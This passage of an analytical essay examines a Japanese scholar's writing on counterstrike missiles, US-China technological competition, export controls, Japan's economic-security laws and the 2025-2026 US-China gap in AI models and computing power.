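On 16 December 2022 the Kishida government adopted counterstrike as policy. It planned to spend about 5 trillion yen over five years on long-range "stand-off" weapons, up from 1.4 trillion. Japan would buy about 400 American Tomahawk cruise missiles and extend the range of its own Type-12 missile from 200 kilometres to 900, and then perhaps 1,500. Shinya Oguma, in a March 2025 study for the defence ministry's research institute, writes that the strategy especially strengthens counterstrike and the ability to keep fighting, to deny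 an attacker success. That aim is close to the one in the subtitle of Kitaoka and Mori's chapter. Mori was among the experts consulted in 2022, but ruling-party studies had pointed in the same direction since 2020, so it is hard to say how much he influenced the result.

Japan has since begun deploying missiles that can reach Chinese territory, according to Narrative Radar, a site that compares news coverage. By the standard of Mori's 2019 talk, acquiring the missiles is easier than commanding them and finding targets. Japan created a joint operations command in March 2025 to direct its three services together, but finding targets is still a weakness. Japan has only nine satellites for surveillance and reconnaissance, according to the International Institute for Strategic Studies, cited in Defence Blog's *Japan prepares long-range strike capability with new missile systems*. Tokyo plans a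 much larger constellation. Until it is working, Japan will depend heavily on American data to use its new missiles at long range, and a Japanese decision to strike back will in practice need American cooperation.

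## Technological competition with China and Japan's economic security

The companies that supply the Pentagon with AI and advanced chips also supply factories, phone networks and foreign customers. In 2018 Mori began to write about these civilian uses as well. He uses the term "technological competition" for the wider rivalry in the military, industrial and information uses of advanced technology.

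### From weapons to national power

Until 2018, Mori's work on technology was mostly about autonomous weapons, Pentagon reorganisation and multi-domain operations. That October he published a short article on the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which reviews foreign purchases of American companies for security risks. A month later, his essay for the Sasakawa Peace Foundation, *貿易とテクノロジーをめぐる米中関係* (2018), described four overlapping contests.

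Mori described four kinds of competition between the United States and China. The two countries were racing to turn advanced technology into economic and military strength. China was also acquiring American technology while Washington tried to stop it, which he called "tactical" competition. A contest between political systems was starting because China was exporting digital surveillance tools. The fourth contest was over information, since Chinese-built networks in other countries might give Beijing access to those countries' data.

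A study by two people at the Pentagon's innovation unit had warned that China obtained much of its American technology legally, through investment and academic exchange. Congress had just acted on this tactical contest in August 2018, when it strengthened the committee that reviews foreign investment and set up a process to identify new technologies that needed export controls. Mori wasn't sure that the US government had a plan behind these measures. He wrote that an American expert at a recent conference had admitted to deep divisions in Washington over China, and that many of the other experts had nodded.

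Mori published a 44-page article, "U.S. Technological Competition with China", in *Asia-Pacific Review* in 2019 and spoke on the subject at the Japan National Press Club that August. According to Tadamichi Koiwai's report of the talk, *中国との技術覇権競争は長引く* (2019), Mori sorted the competition by whether each side sought industrial, military or informational power. He said Americans took the theft of technology so seriously because, by their figures, innovation had produced three quarters of US economic growth since the Second World War. He thought a partial trade deal was possible before the 2020 election but expected the competition over technology to continue. Trump signed such a deal in January 2020.

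### The three areas

The same division appears in *The US-Japan Alliance in an Age of Resurgent Techno-Nationalism*, an April 2020 policy memo for the Sasakawa Peace Foundation by James Schoff, an American specialist on the alliance, and Mori.

Their military examples include the Pentagon's request for more than $2.3 billion for research on AI and 5G networks in 2021. For industry, they cite China's memory chip production, which rose from almost nothing in 2018 to a projected 5 per cent of the world total in 2020. In information communication, China's Huawei was already rolling out 5G equipment in nearly 80 countries.

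5G comes up in all three areas of the memo. The same network can carry military data, run a factory and give its supplier access to a foreign country's communications, so a government that restricts it for one reason also affects the other uses.

### What closing off China would cost

Schoff and Mori ask what level of "openness" would best serve the two allies. Chinese investors and researchers can take knowledge home, and some of it may reach the Chinese military. But they also bring money and skills to American laboratories and start-ups. If the United States keeps them out, it loses less technology to China but may also develop less of its own. Over a long rivalry, the reduced development could matter more than the technology protected.

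In *Managing Technological Competition with China*, a March 2022 paper for the Japan Forum on International Relations, Mori cites an estimate that about 36,000 Chinese doctoral students and at least 30,000 postdoctoral or visiting scholars were working in science and engineering in the United States in 2018. He thought a complete break with China unlikely. In 2020 surveys, only about 15 per cent of American companies in China, and 10 per cent of European and Japanese ones, had decided to move operations to third countries or were considering it. In a talk summarised in RIETI's *AI Supply Chains* (2026), the historian Chris Miller similarly said that no country was close to self-sufficiency in semiconductor technology.

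Neither the memo nor the 2022 paper explains how to determine the right level of openness. The memo calls for careful risk assessments, and Mori later wrote that the balance would depend on the particular problem. This is sensible, but it doesn't much help an official deciding whether to admit a particular student or investor.

Japan's position also differs from America's. Kazuyuki Motohashi's *日米中の科学技術力比較と経済安全保障問題に対するインプリケーション* (2022) compared research papers from the three countries and found that Japan's relative scientific strength had fallen considerably. American and Chinese researchers still worked closely together, while Japanese academics had fewer international ties. Motohashi wanted more of these ties, especially in computer science, where Japan was behind in AI. On these findings, Japan has less AI research to protect than the United States and can learn more from working with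 others. The case for restrictions is stronger in fields such as chipmaking equipment, where Japanese firms are among the world leaders.

### The remedies of 2020

The memo emphasizes investment screening more than export controls as a way to limit Chinese access to technology because, according to some studies, China had learned more by investing in American companies than by taking apart American exports. It also calls for the United States to soften its "maximalist positions" so that allies can agree on common rules, and proposes talks on export controls among the United States, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea.

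The preference for investment screening has not held up well. Chinese direct investment in the United States had already dropped from $46 billion in 2016 to $4.8 billion in 2018, according to *Competing With China on Technology and Innovation* (Schoff and Ito 2019), so there was much less left to screen. The argument about exports is also based on the assumption that the danger is copying. The later American chip controls were instead meant to deny China the use of chips that it could not yet make, even if it had one to examine.

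To promote joint innovation, the memo proposes that the United States and Japan revise their 1988 science agreement and let an existing joint committee fund a few shared priorities. It suggests investing in AI, quantum computing, biosecurity and high-energy-density science, which studies matter under extreme pressure. Japan would also consider strengthening its security clearances, with centralised background checks, so that its researchers could join sensitive projects.

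Schoff and Mori recommend that the allies finance digital infrastructure in strategic parts of Asia and offer third countries packages of trustworthy hardware and software, rather than try to match China project for project. This would give governments an alternative to cheap Chinese equipment, but their memo includes no estimate of what competing on price would cost.

### Export controls and Japanese companies

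By 2022 Mori was focusing more on export controls. One reason was military-civil fusion, China's policy of joining civilian and military research and industry. As the policy drew in more companies and universities, American officials found it harder to tell which Chinese buyers were civilian. They responded by adding names to the US restricted lists and widening the rules on military users.

Those rules can also apply to goods made in Japan. Under the *de minimis* rule, a foreign product may need an American licence if it contains more than a set share of controlled American parts or technology. The direct product rule can cover goods with no American parts if the maker used certain American technology or equipment to produce them. A Japanese company could therefore obey Japanese law and still need Washington's permission to sell to a Chinese customer. China passed its own export control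 law in October 2020, which gave companies a second set of rules to consider.

Mori uses a late 2021 survey of 100 Japanese firms by the think tank Asia Pacific Initiative to show how the confrontation between the United States and China affected business. Of those that answered, 60.8 per cent said it had affected their operations, and 12.5 per cent said they had had to choose between the two countries. Tighter American regulations, including tariffs, had raised costs for 59.5 per cent, and tighter Chinese regulations had done so for 33.8 per cent. The largest group, 47.4 per cent, wanted the Japanese government to give clear direction on how to deal with both sets of regulations, while only 18.6 per cent asked it to take corporate interests into account.

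The sample is small: the 12.5 per cent is only twelve companies, and there are no details of what they had to choose. But the answers about cost support Mori's main proposal, that the United States and Japan should decide together how to apply export controls. Japan could then object to restrictions that went too far, and Washington would gain its allies' consent. Later, a small group of technologically advanced allies could make such decisions jointly.

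Mori thought Japan could contribute little to these talks unless it first knew which technologies it had. He wanted a system for finding dual-use technologies developed in Japan, and a National Technology Strategy for deciding what to do with them. The strategy would separate technologies in which Japan needed some self-sufficiency or trusted suppliers from those in which it could lead foreign markets and become indispensable. It would also include a plan for recruiting skilled people, since he expected China to try harder to attract them.

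### What governments did

Japan passed its Economic Security Promotion Act in May 2022. The law supports supplies of critical goods, screens equipment for essential infrastructure, funds research on important technologies and keeps some sensitive patents secret. Mori's March paper cites the bill, so the paper can't have been the source of the law. Motohashi lists greater autonomy and indispensability among the government's stated aims, and Mori's strategy has much the same goals. These ideas were common in Tokyo by then, so it is hard to credit him with any particular measure.

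The security-clearance law that parliament passed in 2024 is the closest match to the 2020 memo. It took effect in May 2025 and extended clearances to economic information, and the Cabinet Office carries out the background checks centrally. However, the law covers sensitive information that the government holds, so a company's or university's own research doesn't automatically come under it.

Export controls at first developed less as Mori had hoped. In October 2022 the United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China before Japan and the Netherlands, the other main producers of this equipment, had agreed to follow. After talks with Washington, Japan placed 23 types of chipmaking equipment under export controls in July 2023, without naming China. According to the Institute of Geoeconomics's *競合と共存の地経学*, Yasutoshi Nishimura, then Japan's trade minister,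 described the approach in October 2023 as "small yard, high fence", meaning strict control of a limited set of technologies. When the United States extended its equipment rules to more foreign-made products in December 2024, it exempted Japan and the Netherlands, an outcome close to what Mori wanted.

The second Trump administration has made joint decisions harder. In *Economic Security*, a December 2025 chapter for the Japan Institute of International Affairs, Takayama says the administration prefers bilateral bargaining, imposes tariffs on friendly countries and has little enthusiasm for the Wassenaar Arrangement, the main international forum on dual-use exports. The same month, the administration launched Pax Silica, a group that includes Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands. Its small membership is roughly what Mori proposed, but its purpose is to secure supply chains for AI, and it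 doesn't give allies a vote on American export controls.

Mori's 2018 essay anticipated some of this. He expected Trump to make and break deals with China while the underlying rivalry over technology worsened. Takayama likewise finds that Washington has kept trying to hold back China's most advanced chipmaking despite the reversals on tariffs and AI chips. Mori had also doubted that technology could be part of a deal, but in December 2025 Trump said Nvidia could sell its H200 AI chip to China in return for a share of the revenue.

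The United States has since tightened its controls again. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Chinese developers had used data centres abroad to get round the limits on buying chips. Like some earlier American controls, the rule affects businesses in third countries.

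China's export restrictions have become more urgent for Japan than Mori's 2022 paper suggested. He mentioned Chinese economic coercion but wrote mostly about technology going to China. In 2025 China tightened its export controls on rare earths and other materials that foreign factories need, then suspended some of them for a year after talks with Washington. A speaker at a Brookings (2026) event in May said the Japanese government was planning to revise the 2022 act and expand its industrial policy.

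### Choosing Japan's technologies

Mori later worked on a method for the kind of survey he had proposed. Yuichi Hosoya, Mori and Michito Tsuruoka (2024), in *国際政策動向・情勢分析 最終報告書*, advised the Cabinet Office on how a planned government think tank could identify technologies that Japan needs. They found that an analyst cannot derive a list of technologies directly from world events, because governments respond to the same event differently. The analyst first has to work out which policies Japan might adopt, and then look for technologies that would support them.

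For supply chains, the analyst would map where essential goods come from and ask regional specialists about the risk of conflict along the supply routes. Companies would estimate their losses if supplies stopped, and officials would list possible responses. Technical experts would then look for inventions that could support a response or replace the missing goods. The report's example is a war over Taiwan. Japan imported about 2.7 trillion yen of communications equipment from China in 2022. In 2021, it imported 1.9 trillion yen of electrical equipment from Taiwan, mostly semiconductors and other electronic parts.

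For defence, the report proposes net assessment, the Pentagon's method of comparing rival forces to find lasting differences between them. The chapter's author learned the method in a 2014 training course in Washington and was very probably Mori, who was at George Washington University for most of that year. Analysts would compare how each side uses a technology, including its military networks, research base and rules. For example, if both armies adopt AI for command, one may have better data or install the systems faster.

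The report says forecasts are unreliable, since nobody in 2019 could have foreseen both the pandemic and the war in Ukraine. It also includes an Australian think tank's rankings, which show why a country like Japan has to be selective. In November 2023, Japan ranked 3rd in materials for high-power semiconductors and 4th in quantum sensors, but 11th in machine learning and 20th in AI algorithms and accelerator chips.

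The report gives Europe a larger role than Mori's earlier papers did. It recommends working mainly with the European Commission on civilian technology and with the United States on defence. The report has three authors, so the larger role for Europe may not have been Mori's idea.

### Can anyone catch up with an early lead?

One of the memo's strongest claims is that an early lead in the new technologies "could be nearly impossible to overcome". The idea is that whoever first combines large amounts of data with leadership in AI and quantum computing could take over some markets before competitors arrive. Better products would then bring in more users, whose data would improve the products further.

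The memo credits this argument to Schoff and Ito and repeats much of their 2019 text. They said only that such dominance was "possible". The memo keeps that wording in its text but puts the stronger claim above it. It also leaves out aircraft manufacturing, the one industry they named where late entry had stayed difficult. In his 2019 press club talk, Mori said that no country could easily monopolise military technology for long, because private companies were producing it so quickly. Both claims can be true, since the first is about markets and the second is about weapons, but the talk fits better with the Pentagon's premise that the competition has no end point.

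The evidence so far on AI models is mostly against the memo, because American companies' early lead in chatbots hasn't kept Chinese companies out of the competition. Recorded Future's *Measuring the US-China AI Gap* (2025) put Chinese models three to six months behind American ones in May 2025. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) found a similar gap on 3 December 2026, when China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best model that anyone can download, was about three months behind the best closed models on public sale.

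But China hasn't overtaken the leading American laboratories either, and they have stronger models that they have not released. A lag of a few months may also matter more in some uses than in others. In October 2026 the research group Epoch AI estimated that downloadable models lagged by six to seven months in cybersecurity, where a short lead could be enough to find an opponent's weaknesses first. The economist Jason Furman, in *Who'll win AI race?* (Sweet, 2026), similarly expects being first to matter only in some areas.

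The American lead in computing power looks much harder to close. Epoch AI estimated in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026) that the Horinger site, one of China's largest, had only about 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest data center, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and Huawei's chips use more energy for the same work. So there may be a lasting advantage in AI, but it comes more from chip manufacturing and export controls than from the data monopolies described in the memo.

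The November 2026 chip rule will show how much Chinese developers have relied on American hardware abroad. Moonshot, the company behind Kimi, expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access to that hardware, according to unnamed sources cited by The Business Times. If that happens, the three-month gap could widen quickly.

### AI as a source of power

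The 2018 essay, the 2020 memo and the 2022 paper treat AI mainly as a way to strengthen states. The essay also discusses the danger of AI as a cheap means of censorship and surveillance, and Mori warned in his 2019 talk on defence that an enemy might deceive military systems. None of these works discusses whether people could lose control of advanced AI, or how to make its goals match theirs.

Other Japanese specialists have studied AI in the same way. *生成AIの開発競争をめぐる地経学* (塩野, 齊藤 et al., 2025) compares how well the United States, China, Europe and Japan turn money, talent and computing power into national power through generative AI. This approach is natural for people who study rivalry between states, and it doesn't mean Mori thinks AI's other risks are small. But those risks could change the policy advice. Furman regards AI going rogue as a problem the United States and China share, which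 would give them a reason to cooperate on safety even while they compete for chips and markets.
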